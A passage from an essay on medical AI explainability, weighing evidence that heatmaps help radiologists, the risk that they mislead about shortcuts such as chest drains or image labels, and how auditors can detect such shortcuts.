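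The strongest evidence for heatmaps is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the system's output alone. With heatmaps, they followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Most studies of heatmaps don't measure this kind of benefit. The result fits the view that heatmaps are good for finding things, since a radiologist who knows where to look can use her training to judge whether the shadow is a lesion.

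Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The study used tables of data on criminal records and forests, where each feature has a name. A highlighted patch of lung is much less certain to support such predictions.

The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks. A radiologist who explains a diagnosis by "a cloudy area at the base of the left lung" names a property that a colleague can check, while a coloured patch only marks a place. Hatherley and colleagues concede a further difficulty in a footnote, with the example of a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about their own role. The stated reason may be a good one, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, if a COVID-19 classifier relied on the letters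 in the corner of the image while its heatmap highlighted the lungs, a doctor would expect it to work wherever lungs look the same, but it would fail at the next hospital.

One reply to the complaint that explanations make doctors trust a system too much is that human explanations do so too, and that design can limit the damage. Software could require doctors to record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, make them wait 30 seconds for it, or show several explanations instead of one. These measures may reduce blind trust, but they do not make a misleading heatmap more accurate.

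Advocates of explanations can point to gaps in validation. A doctor cannot tell from average accuracy what to do when the system disagrees with her about a particular patient. Average accuracy can also hide a complete failure on one disease, as with the two vision-language models that never found a pneumothorax. Testing at more hospitals will not reveal a shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a tube called a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray predicts the label "pneumothorax" everywhere. A classifier that relies on drains would pass an external test but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

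Comparing a classifier's accuracy on X-rays with and without a chest drain would reveal that it relies on drains, but auditors first have to suspect this. A heatmap can help because radiologists can recognize a drain by its location and shape. Underexposure has no such location or shape, so auditors need image edits like those of Lang and colleagues to identify it. A hospital can then check whether the classifier raises more false alarms on its darker or paler films.
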